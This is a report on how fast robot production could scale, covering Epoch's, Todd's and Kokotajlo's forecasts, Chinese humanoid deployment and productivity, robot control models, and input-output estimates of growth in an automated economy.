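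Some companies expect to grow much faster. EYOU, a Shanghai company that sells complete robot joints, sold 95,000 in 2025. At a trade show, it forecast that it would ship more than a million in 2026 (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom*). At 20 to 30 joints per robot, a million would be enough for 33,000 to 50,000 humanoids, about as many as Morgan Stanley expects from all of China.

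### Epoch's range for 2030

Factories and reducer production would have to expand at the same time, and both are slow to start. If demand surged at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of rapid growth before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by then. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on schedule. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably humanoids with simple hands.

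This estimate is lower than the 10 to 30 million suggested by the wartime cases, but it is the better one because historical growth rates don't show which part will run out. The wartime calculation also assumes three full years of rapid growth, even though new robot factories would produce little in the first year.

Production of other robots could grow sooner. Four-legged robots need fewer small reducers and are already made in larger numbers, so Denain and Rivière expect production to reach 8 to 15 million a year by the end of 2030. Drones don't need specialised factories, and they think 100 to 200 million a year is achievable, though propellers and possibly chips would eventually limit production.

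### A billion robots from car factories

In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reached a figure about a hundred times the top of Epoch's plausible range. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, built on Shulman's idea of turning car plants over to robots. He estimated that they could make about a billion a year, perhaps in under five years. The calculation goes by weight:

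- The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and at 1,500 kilograms each they weigh 135 billion kilograms.
- If half of that capacity is lost in the conversion, 67.5 billion kilograms remain.
- At 80 kilograms per robot, this makes 844 million robots, which Todd rounds to a billion.

Each car given up therefore yields 9.4 robots. China makes roughly 30 million cars a year, so if its car industry alone made robots instead, it would produce about 280 million a year on the same assumptions.

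Todd thinks demand could reach that level because robots would be so cheap to run. He starts from a price of $100,000 and assumes costs fall 20% with each doubling of production, as they have for solar power. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, which would bring the price to about $10,000. If such a robot worked day and night for three years, the hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour. Some Chinese humanoids already sell for less than $10,000, though they can't yet replace a worker.

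Todd's calculation has the same weak point as Shulman's, since car plants don't make precision gearboxes. Building a billion of the simple humanoids in Denain and Rivière's calculation each year would take 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current world output. Even the 280 million from China's car plants would take 560 times current output.

An estimate based on factory floor space is also much lower. Denain and Rivière estimate that a square foot of factory yields about as many humanoids as cars. If so, converting every car plant in the world would produce around 80 million humanoids a year, about 27 million of them in China. These numbers are still very large, but they are a tenth of Todd's.

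Readers raised similar doubts in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a discussion of Todd's essay on the forum LessWrong. One argued that humanoids have many more joints than other machines and need lighter, costlier materials, so each kilogram might take twice as much processing as a kilogram of car. Todd agreed that he should have included this factor, which would cut the world total to about 420 million robots and China's to 140 million. Another reader noted that people would still want cars. Todd replied that converting half the plants would still give half a billion robots, and that he was only aiming for the right order of magnitude.

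Supplying batteries for a billion robots a year would mean roughly doubling the world's battery production, which is hard but much easier than making enough gearboxes. Todd puts Optimus's power use at 0.3 kilowatts, so a 2-kilowatt-hour battery would run it for more than six hours. A billion of those batteries would total 2 billion kilowatt-hours, about as much as the world already makes in a year by Epoch's count. Todd also mentioned a suggestion that this many robots would need ten times the world's current lithium production, which seems too pessimistic.

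A reader of Todd's newsletter objected that the assembly plant is rarely the bottleneck. A large car factory depends on a whole region of suppliers, who have suppliers of their own, and bad weather or illness among workers anywhere in the chain can stop the line. The reader also thought that going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years, because each robot would need precise assembly and then whole-body calibration. That estimate assumes a robot with 240 independent movements, but a typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, which suggests far fewer. The point about suppliers is much stronger, because a company that converts its own plant has converted only the last stage of production.

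### Tesla's conversion at Fremont

Tesla is now trying to switch part of its factory in Fremont, California, from making cars to making Optimus humanoid robots. The last Model S and Model X cars came off the line in May 2026, and workers removed the old equipment in 46 days, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* (2026). By October, Tesla had begun making the robots there.

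*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that most of Tesla's line meant to produce a million Optimus robots a year is in place. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said it would take at least another year to reach the full rate of about 20,000 a week, because parts of the design are still changing. An Optimus engineer said the hand and the custom gears are among the hardest pieces of hardware, and the gears still have reliability problems. Tesla also has to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use.

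Tesla's Optimus robot has around 10,000 parts, and Musk says output will depend on the weakest link in the supply chain (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Tesla has not disclosed how many robots it has made. In early December, Musk said Optimus could reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*).

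If Tesla meets that date, it will have gone from cars to mass-produced robots in about a year and a half, well within Todd's five years. The planned output also supports his figure of 9.4 robots per car. Tesla used to list the old line's capacity as about 100,000 cars a year, so a million robots would be ten for every car. But the million is only a design target for now, and Musk's schedules have often slipped. If each robot used as many planetary reducers as Epoch's simple humanoid, a million of them would also need twice the world's current supply, before counting demand from other companies.

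### Wartime effort or superintelligence

Kokotajlo answered Todd in the LessWrong discussion with two scenarios, which he called wild guesses. In the first, people run the expansion as if humanoids were the key to winning a world war. He suggested output might grow tenfold each year, from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years.

Todd relied on the history of wartime industry, which he noticed had not quite managed tenfold growth for five years running. By his quick reading, production of combat aircraft grew about tenfold in one or two years early in the war and then roughly doubled each year. Even two tenfold years followed by three doublings would turn 10,000 robots a year into 8 million. That is in line with Denain and Rivière's plausible range, although they start later and from a larger base.

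In Kokotajlo's second scenario, superintelligent AI directs everything and governments waive the usual rules. He guessed that production would then reach a billion robots a year within about one year. He argued that such an AI would need far less practice than a human company because it could study decades of records from carmakers and robot companies. It might take a week to plan how to refit existing factories to make a million robots a year, and six months to carry out the plan. He also noted that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, which he took as a sign that better management can overcome many supposed bottlenecks.

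SpaceX is another of Musk's companies, so Fremont is a fair comparison for the first step. Tesla hopes to reach a million robots a year about 18 months after its last cars left the line. Doing it in six months would be three times as fast, which doesn't seem outlandish for an AI much more capable than any manager. Going from a million to a billion in the following six months is much harder to believe. Output would have to grow a thousandfold, and gearbox makers would first need new machine tools from companies that would themselves have to expand. Kokotajlo's comparison shows that some organisations finish projects several times faster than others, but not that a whole supply chain could grow a thousandfold in six months.

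Another commenter doubted the wartime comparison, arguing that a 1940s car factory may have been more like an aircraft factory than a modern car factory is like a robot factory. Kokotajlo replied that cars and humanoids share the same basic components, including batteries, motors, chips and sensors, and that the tolerances seem similar. Tesla's trouble with hands and gears is evidence against his claim about tolerances.

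But he had in mind a minimal robot, one that might stay plugged in, work slowly with thick fingers and wear out after a year. Robots like that would be easier to make, but the number at work would never exceed one year's production. Repairs could extend their lives, but spare joints need reducers too. One commenter calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and need 22 times the usual maintenance.

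### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Estimate | Humanoids | Time allowed | Who runs the expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | 1.5–3 million a year, plausibly 5–10 million | 3 years after a demand shock | People |
| Todd | About 1 billion a year | Perhaps under 5 years | People |
| Kokotajlo, wartime effort | About 1 billion a year | 5 years | People |
| Kokotajlo, superintelligence | About 1 billion a year | About 1 year | AI |
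| Lee | 100 million to 1 billion in total | 10–20 years after a working prototype | Ordinary companies |

Much of the gap between Epoch's and Todd's forecasts comes from the different dates they cover. If production reached 10 million robots a year at the end of 2030 and kept multiplying by 3.5 to 5.5 each year, as in the wartime comparison, it would be between 120 and 300 million a year two years later, provided parts makers kept up. Forecasts for year three and year five can therefore differ more than tenfold even if they agree about how industry works.

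Lee, whose timetable looks much slower, is counting robots at work, while the others count robots made each year. In his debate with Cotra, he compares humanoids to Waymo's self-driving taxis, which basically work but will still need years to spread. Making a steady 10 million robots a year would produce 100 million in ten years, if none wore out, so Lee and Epoch could both be right.

Better engineers, human or artificial, would help most with delays like Tesla's current one, because they could settle the design of a robot hand sooner and spot a failing supplier earlier. Todd guesses that superintelligence would make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. Some delays would shrink less, because engineers would still have to run a new hand for a long time to find out whether it lasts.

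The estimates also depend on whether robots help to build robots. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought this would be the dominant source of growth and that Todd's numbers would soon be far too low without it. Todd doubted that it would matter much at first, because human workers are already plentiful. Epoch's staffing figures support him. Even on the high estimate, assembling 10 million humanoids a year takes fewer than a million people. Assembling a billion a year would take 4 to 12 million workers at the same ratios, or nearly 80 million at RoboFab's planned staffing, not counting anyone who makes the parts. Human labour could then become scarce, and robots able to do the work would remove that limit. Denain and Rivière also expect robots to speed up production only after the first few waves, and only if they are capable enough to build factories and make components.

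## Can the robots China makes do the work of people?

Chinese humanoids can do some repetitive factory jobs, but usually at half a person's speed or less, and most of those sold so far don't do factory work. They therefore supply much less labour than the number shipped suggests. But their control software is improving quickly, and companies can load better software onto robots they have already sold.

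### Who buys the humanoids

Other evidence supports Denain and Rivière's judgement that most humanoid purchases are for research or marketing. Interact Analysis, a market research firm, estimates that world production of humanoids rose tenfold in 2025, to more than 20,000, while real-world use grew by only 10%. Marco Wang, one of its researchers, says that most humanoids deployed in China are in government-sponsored research centres (*Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, The Irish Times, 2026).

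Even a sale to a factory doesn't prove that the robot is useful there. Paul Triolo, an analyst who toured Chinese robot makers in March, reports in Tech Buzz China's *On the Ground in China’s Humanoid Robotics Moment* that some of them were selling humanoids to factories that their own investors owned or ran. Michael Tam, UBTECH's chief brand officer, said manufacturers were racing to order robots to avoid falling behind competitors. Airbus, which UBTECH had just announced as a customer, described their work together as "a very early concept testing phase".

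Larger orders are on the way. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) reports an order for 2,000 humanoids involving the sewing-equipment maker Jack Technology, and a plan by the carmaker BYD to put more than 20,000 of its own in its plants during 2026. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that the Chinese government wants the industry to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 by the end of the year. If those robots are delivered and stay in use, factory use will grow far faster than it did in 2025.

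### Speed and errors on the factory floor

Almost all the numbers on Chinese humanoids at work come from their makers. UBTECH said in January that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. That figure is fairly credible because UBTECH would benefit from giving a higher one. The company hopes to reach 80% by 2027. Its *Humanoid Robot* page also describes Walkers sorting bolts and moving trays at a wind-turbine factory.

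Aitu, a company in Zhejiang, makes a robot that feeds cloth to sewing machines. In July it told Xinhua that the robot separated pieces of cloth successfully 97% of the time, for one fabric and one type of product. A month earlier, its chief executive had told 潮新闻 that the robot was only 20% to 30% as efficient as a person. The paper's reporter watched it take 10 seconds just to bring a piece of cloth to the table. At that pace, a 3% failure rate means one failure every five or six minutes.

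PIABOT Robotics gives better figures for its G2 robot. On one car-parts line, a worker took about 18 seconds to cut the threads in a seat-belt component, while the G2 took as little as 12.9 seconds, up to 40% faster. PIABOT says that in a trial at an electronics manufacturer, the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours, or one every 12.6 seconds, without an error.

A perfect shift is weaker evidence of a robot's reliability than it sounds. A robot that fails at random once every 2.7 hours, on average, will still complete about one eight-hour shift in 20 without a mistake. A company that ran 20 shifts could expect one perfect shift to publicise.

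Figures for hours between failures are scarce, and one of the few long runs with public numbers took place in the United States. A robot from the Californian company Figure loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in South Carolina, an average of one every 50 seconds, according to Live in the Future. The work exposed weaknesses in the forearm and wrist electronics, which Figure redesigned for its next model, Sacra reports. BMW has since taken 40 of the new robots. In August a BMW logistics executive said Figure's robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). That deserves more weight than a maker's claim because it comes from a customer.

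Outsiders have trouble seeing Chinese humanoid robots at work. When a 潮新闻 reporter visited the carmaker Zeekr's plant, the humanoids were missing because engineers had sent them back to the laboratory for adjustment. Other manufacturers had repeatedly declined visits, most often giving the same reason.

Rivière and Denain found that autonomous robots of every shape typically take 3 to 10 times as long as a person to do a task. In an uncut one-hour video, a Figure humanoid sorted parcels with a claimed accuracy of 95% and took about four times as long as an average worker. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that the humanoids plugging connectors into its battery packs work at human speed with 99% reliability. That would be impressive if accurate, because the connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag.

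The most dependable machines aren't humanoids. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows goods of many shapes, works at close to human speed. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time. But companies can lay out a warehouse to suit the robot, which is much harder to do with a building site or a mine.

### Converting robots into workers

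A simple formula converts a fleet of robots into the number of full-time workers it could replace, counting a working year as 2,000 hours:

worker-equivalents = robots × (hours run per year ÷ 2,000) × speed relative to a person

China's industry ministry expects the country to make 100,000 humanoids in 2026. If each ran at half a person's speed for 6,000 hours a year, a little over 16 hours every day, it would work three times as long as a person with a 2,000-hour working year. Together the robots would do the work of 100,000 × 3 × 0.5 = 150,000 people, or about 0.14% of China's 105 million manufacturing employees.

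The result depends heavily on which speed is right:

| Speed relative to a person | Where the speed comes from | Worker-equivalents of 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.33 | Typical autonomous robots, Rivière and Denain | 30,000–100,000 |
| 0.2–0.3 | Aitu's garment robot, maker's figure | 60,000–90,000 |
| 0.25 | Figure's parcel sorter, Rivière and Denain | 75,000 |
| 0.3–0.5 | UBTECH's Walker S2, maker's figure | 90,000–150,000 |
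| 0.8 | UBTECH's target for 2027 | 240,000 |
| 1.4 | PIABOT's G2 at its best, on one task, maker's figure | 420,000 |

A robot that works 6,000 hours a year needs only a third of a person's speed to match one full-time worker. Slow robots can therefore be worth buying, and Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle. But the 6,000 hours are an assumption, and the BMW robot's whole run lasted less than 2,000 hours. If robots worked a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, 100,000 of them at half speed would replace only 50,000 people.

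Robots also need some human labour. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry robot that runs on its own 92% of the time. If a person has to take over for the other 8%, a robot working 6,000 hours needs 480 hours of human labour, or 0.24 of a worker. That lowers the gain from 1.5 workers to 1.26 for a robot at half human speed, and from 0.6 to 0.36 for one at a fifth of human speed.

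The formula can also be used to check Aitu's estimate that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. A robot working at a quarter of a person's speed for 6,000 hours a year would replace three quarters of a worker. If a worker costs about 80,000 yuan a year, the robot would save 60,000 yuan a year. To pay for itself in 18 months, it could cost no more than 90,000 yuan, which is about the starting price of an industrial humanoid. If it worked only a single shift, the limit would be 30,000 yuan.

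Today's factory humanoids supply very little labour. UBTECH says it delivered 500 in 2025. Even if all of them ran 6,000 hours a year at the speeds UBTECH gives, they would do the work of only 450 to 750 people.

The formula leaves out which jobs the robots can do. Robots that can stack as many boxes as 150,000 people still can't repair a power line. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says humanoids can perform individual processes well but can't run a whole production flow without people.

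### Dexterity, touch and data

Robots have improved much faster at walking and balancing than at handling objects. *China's Humanoid Robots Aren’t Ready* (Rui, 2026), an account of two tours of Chinese factories and robot companies, reports that the Chinese company EngineAI taught a robot to cartwheel using only videos and less than 10 hours of computing. Rui points out that a backflip mostly requires a robot to control its own body, while useful work requires it to deal with objects and people it doesn't control. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the American company Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people are bad at judging progress in robotics because acrobatics can be easier for a robot than picking up a Coke can.

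Robot hands are part of the difficulty. UBTECH's Walker and Aitu's robot both need a person to swap their hands when they change tasks. Human hands can make many more independent movements than most robot hands, and Triolo reports that the size and power of today's motors limit how many joints fit in a hand. Driving a screw is still hard for a humanoid because it has to line up the threads. When a nut is slightly out of specification, an experienced mechanic adjusts the angle by hand before tightening it.

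That kind of adjustment depends on touch. Engineers in China distinguish a robot's "big brain", which decides to pick up a cup, from the "small brain" that controls the grip. The small brain has to measure forces and respond to slipping many times a second. Touch sensors remain a weak point. Lou compares handling fabric to picking up tofu, which deforms under too much force and falls if held too loosely. Physical Intelligence has taught a robot to open a lock with a key, but at a fifth of human speed. Its robots succeeded about 52% of the time across the set of difficult tasks that included the key.

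Robots are also harder to make reliable in a factory than in a laboratory. Dust and reflections confuse cameras, and constant running overheats and wears out parts. Mistakes are often permanent. Ryan Julian, a robotics researcher who worked at Google DeepMind, notes in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming* that a robot can't undo knocking a cup off a table the way someone can undo an edit in a document.

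Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, the ability to use a skill on new objects, in new places or for new tasks. Most demonstrations show a robot doing one task in the setting where it trained. More varied training data should help, but collecting it takes a lot of labour. At a UBTECH data centre in Liuzhou, Rui found that each task took 200 to 300 hours of a person guiding the robot through the motion again and again. Many of the recorded movements were unusable.

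### The strongest control models

Most leading robotics companies now use robot foundation models, neural networks that learn general skills from large amounts of data before engineers tune them for particular jobs. The Toyota Research Institute compared one such model with models each trained for a single task, using 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. Rivière and Denain report that the general model did at least as well on nearly every task.

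The most reliable result of 2026 on a hard household task may be for folding laundry. The American start-up Sunday says its ACT-2 model succeeded 99.1% of the time across nine types of garment, with 778 successful folds and about seven failures (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 466*). T-shirts and shorts were easiest, but the success rate stayed above 90% even for blouses. Sunday also says the improvements carry over to homes the robot hasn't seen.

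Figure ran a broader test in September, with much lower scores. Its Helix 2.5 model had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version without Figure's data on human behaviour.

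A whole-task score looks low partly because errors add up across steps. If making a bed takes ten steps and any failure ruins the result, a robot that succeeds 56% of the time must get each step right about 94% of the time. The version that succeeded 9% of the time would have gotten each step right about 79% of the time. To finish the task 99% of the time, the robot would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time, making about one sixtieth as many mistakes as it does now.

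Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a single model that matches the company's earlier specialist models and can do some tasks missing from its training data. According to TokenFeed, the specialists had folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes, and the new model also folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which it had no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as people using the same arms for the first time.

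The same model's success at using an air fryer rose from 5% to 95% after researchers spent half an hour improving its instructions, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*. The model still can't carry out a long task, such as making toast, from one general command unless someone talks it through the steps. These robots may therefore have more skill than their scores suggest, and clearer instructions from a language model could help them use some of it.

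These are all the companies' own tests, and no common test ranks them. Scores on public benchmarks can be much lower. On MolmoSpaces, Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 model scored 20.5%, and a version compressed by another company, Multiverse Computing, scored 30.8%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*.

American companies appear to lead, because Figure, Sunday and Physical Intelligence reported the strongest of these results. The best comparable Chinese result is an older one from ByteDance, whose robot threaded shoelaces through eyelets 83% of the time and was about five times slower than a person. Chinese AI companies are now putting more effort into robots, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have begun work on robot control. But the American lead has not yet made robots a business. Physical Intelligence had no revenue in October, even as it discussed a valuation of about $20 billion,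 according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026).

### Is control all that's missing?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the bottleneck for robots is control rather than hardware, and that AGI would provide it. He reasons that an AI able to do every job people can do remotely would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require them. It could then use the same skills to operate a machine.

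His main evidence is that machines can do skilled work when people control them remotely. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. Using remote control, operators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery. Tesla's Optimus served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently with people controlling it remotely. Understanding AI takes this as a sign that the hardware was good enough to tend bar but the software wasn't.

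Binder also thinks people overrate hands. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and robot hands are already better than that. Engineers could also fix a tool directly to a robot's arm, so that no hand had to hold it. Rui found that Chinese companies mostly attach the new robot hands to ordinary factory arms. China already has about two million industrial robots, so better control and better hands could add useful capacity without any new humanoids.

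Remote control shows that a machine can do a job, but not that it can do it cheaply enough. Binder says remote control was worthwhile only when a person couldn't be there. Surgeons and nuclear engineers can accept slow, costly equipment that needs frequent maintenance, but a garment factory can't. An amputee using a hook also has a human shoulder and elbow, and can feel resistance through the arm. The evidence supports Binder's claim that today's machines could do far more under better control, but it is much weaker support for the idea that they would do it at a competitive price for thousands of hours.

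Sceptics expect slower progress because the physical world varies so much. Not Boring argues that robots will gradually take on more varied tasks in more varied places, rather than automate the world through a single breakthrough. Julian imagines a robot that could assemble unfamiliar IKEA furniture after reading the manual, and guesses that it might be 10 to 20 years away. A more modest goal he describes is a robot that learns one job for a business using a week to a month of data. Such a robot wouldn't replace workers in general, but it could make automation worthwhile in many more places. Lou expects companies to test robots in single processes until 2028 and to begin coordinating them across several tasks between 2028 and 2030.

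The disagreement is partly about whether general intelligence carries over to movement. In August 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't complete a set of tasks with a four-legged robot on its own, and people working with the model took 181 minutes. By May 2026 Opus 4.7 had done all but one of the tasks alone in under ten minutes, according to Clark, who co-founded Anthropic. The company hadn't specifically tried to improve its models at robotics. This is good evidence for Binder's view, but the robot had no fingers, and the one task Opus 4.7 failed was moving a ball back to its starting position.

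Fine control also has to happen faster than a large model in a distant data centre can respond. Julian says a walking robot may have 10 milliseconds to decide where to put its foot, and that the robot generally has to make any decision needed in less than about a second on board. AGI would therefore have to train or write smaller control systems to run on the robot, which seems well within its abilities if it had enough data and could test the results.

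The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) takes a position between the two. New frontier models don't usually lead directly to better robot models today, because robotics companies mostly train their own models on their own data. Above some level of ability, though, frontier models might control robots themselves or find much better ways to train them. Progress could then be faster than past trends in robotics suggest. This view seems the most plausible, because the sceptics describe the current path well but give little reason to think that much smarter AI would have to follow it.

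Forecasts of rapid progress along the current path have been too optimistic so far. Rintamaki's *The One Nine Thesis*, written before the year's main results, suggested that robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% general reliability by the end of 2026. Sunday's robot exceeds 90% reliability at folding laundry, but Figure's 56% in unfamiliar homes is closer to a measure of general work, and it is well below the forecast.

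### Would a larger fleet make robots more capable?

If robots need data from the physical world, a country that makes more of them might also have the most capable ones. UBTECH's Tam describes a cycle: robots at work collect data, the data makes the next robots better, and customers then buy more. Rui thinks China's real advantage is a similar loop that also includes local governments, factories, suppliers and customers. On this view, early robots don't have to be very useful, because their owners learn from using them.

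Local governments are paying to start the loop. Liuzhou funds the data centre that Rui visited and plans to sell the recordings to other robotics companies. In Cixi, a manufacturing hub in Zhejiang, a centre with 40 robots expects to provide more than 90 hours of effective training a day. That is only a little over two hours per robot, but at 200 to 300 hours per task, it would be enough for 110 to 160 new tasks a year.

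Working robots could collect far more data. A fleet of 100,000, each running 6,000 hours a year, would log 600 million hours annually, compared with about 33,000 at the Cixi centre. But most of the fleet's hours would be nearly identical. A robot that has threaded the same seat-belt part 2,000 times in a shift will probably learn very little from threading it again, and much less from a thousand hours of that task than from one hour with an unfamiliar part.

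Fleets should help most with rare failures, which take more attempts to collect as a robot improves. At a 99.1% success rate, it takes about 110,000 attempts to see a thousand failures, and at 99.9% it takes a million. Sunday found that its last remaining errors appeared only after the robot had run repeatedly in the real world, and that its model could learn by recovering from them. Physical Intelligence has also published a method for improving its models through their own experience of real tasks.

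At the G2's pace, however, a thousand robots would make more than two million attempts in a single shift. A few thousand robots doing varied work would therefore encounter most of the common failures, and any large robot maker could build that many. Expanding the fleet to a million would add much less unless the robots also worked in many more kinds of places.

China may also struggle to pool its data because its many humanoid companies use different hands, joints and sensors. When Rui asked in Liuzhou whether recordings from one company's robots would work for another's, people there treated it as a problem to solve later. Physical Intelligence's T-shirt result suggests that it can be solved, at least for some skills. But a company has less need for a large fleet of its own if skills transfer well between different robots.

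Some of the best recent data came from people rather than robots. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of video from cameras that people wore. The Cixi centre would need about 30 years to collect that many hours. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% also came from data on human behaviour. Video doesn't record grip force directly, so robots will probably still need some practice. Even so, these results weaken the argument that only a country with a huge fleet can train capable robots.

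The loop is also hard to start, because few customers will give varied work to robots that can't yet do it. Denain and Rivière expect capable humanoids to generate training data that improves them further, but only once companies have deployed large numbers of them. Subsidised training centres and the research purchases that make today's sales figures misleading can solve part of this problem. China's production scale is therefore likely to help more with making a robot that mostly works dependable enough for a factory than with producing the first robot able to do general work. Scale would also matter less if human video turned out to be enough to train robots, though China's 105 million manufacturing employees would give it plenty of skilled work to film.

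## If capable robots were plentiful, what would limit industrial growth?

If good robots were cheap and plentiful, industry could grow only as fast as it could build more factories, machine tools, steelworks and power stations. Damon Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Growth would be slower at first, and energy production would take roughly four to five years to double for the first time. These estimates assume that machines can already do every job in industry, which today's robots can't.

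### What an input-output table records

An input-output table shows what each industry buys from every other industry. For example, aluminium smelters buy electricity and ore, and aircraft manufacturers buy aluminium. In the US, the Bureau of Economic Analysis builds these tables from a survey of businesses that the Census Bureau runs every five years. The latest detailed set covers about 400 industries in 2017.

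The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

Other official tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Combining the tables shows how much an industry has to use up in inputs, own in equipment, and replace each year to make a dollar's worth of goods a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, Binder uses these figures to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output and its production methods stay fixed.

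If nobody consumes anything, all output has to go into one of three uses:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment

Equipment has to grow at the same rate as output, so the last term equals the growth rate times all the equipment in use. The von Neumann rate is the highest growth rate at which this equation balances for every industry at once.

### An economy with two industries

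Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and the machines need no workers. In a steelworks, one machine makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. In a machine factory, one machine turns 10 tonnes of steel into a new machine each year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

In an example with 150 machines, 50 are in the steelworks and 100 are in the machine factory. The steelworks produces 1,000 tonnes a year, exactly enough for the factory to make 100 machines. Fifteen of those replace worn-out machines and 85 are extra, so the stock grows at 85 ÷ 150, or 57% a year. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.57 = 1.2 years.

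Growth depends heavily on the mix of industries. With 75 machines in each place, the factory would make only 75 new ones, half the steel would be wasted, and growth would fall to 40%. The best possible split gives 57% growth, which is this economy's von Neumann rate. Binder's calculation likewise finds the best mix of about 400 industries and the resulting growth rate.

### Doubling in about a year

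Binder finds that output could double every 1.1 years with American production methods and today's working hours if labour were free. Labour wouldn't be quite free, because someone would have to make the robots and the computers that control them. Robots cost $30,000 each in his central case, and both robots and computing are ten times as expensive in his pessimistic case.

| How hard factories run | Doubling time, free labour | Central costs | Ten times the cost |
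|---|---|---|---|
| As they do today | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| At full capacity within today's shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of every week | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Today's economy grows far more slowly than one with plentiful robots could, because extra factories would have no workers to run them. It consumes about four fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could make their own workers, there would be a reason to reinvest much more.

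The makeup of the economy would also be very different. Construction would account for about 20% of output, up from under 5% today, and machinery for 17%, up from 1%. The share from primary metals would be 11 times what it is today. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4%, and data centres for 0.5%.

These estimates all use American tables. As a check, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries using coarser data. The doubling times ranged from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look unreliable.

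China isn't among the 18 because Binder couldn't find reliable data for it. He guesses that it would grow somewhat faster than the United States, since its industry uses more labour and less equipment. American history fits his guess, as production in 1947 was also more labour-intensive, and the maximum growth rate calculated from that year's table is more than double the 2017 rate.

### Why cheap robots matter less than they seem to

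A capable robot would pay for itself quickly. If it costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, it has to work 1,000 hours to earn back its price, which takes about six weeks if it runs day and night. At the same rate, Unitree's G1, which sells for around $13,500, would need 450 hours, or less than three weeks, but it is child-sized and can't yet do a worker's job.

The saving depends on local wages. At 80,000 yuan a year for 2,000 hours of work, a Chinese worker costs about $6 an hour. A $30,000 robot would still be an excellent investment, paying for itself in around seven months.

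At today's prices, a robot with a six-week payback would earn enough in six weeks to buy a second one. The total number of robots couldn't double that quickly, though, because their owners would all need more gearboxes, factory space and electricity at once, and having the money wouldn't make them available. A short payback would make investors want more robots, but growth would depend on how quickly everything else could expand.

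The two-industry economy shows why the robots' price has so little effect on growth. Suppose every machine now needs a robot to operate it, and a robot takes 5% as much steel and machine time to make as a machine does. The doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 1.3. If robots take ten times as much steel and machine time, it rises to 2.0 years. The inputs are made up, but the results are close to Binder's because robots are a small part of the equipment in both cases. Cutting the price from $30,000 to $13,500 can't do more for growth than making the robots free, and in Binder's model even free robots and free computing shorten the doubling time by only about a month.

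Binder's central case assumes each robot runs nearly all the time at human speed, so it does the work of about four full-time employees. A robot running 6,000 hours a year at half speed does the work of only 1.5. Even at $100,000 each, such robots would cost about nine times as much per worker replaced as in his central case. That cost is just inside the range he tested.

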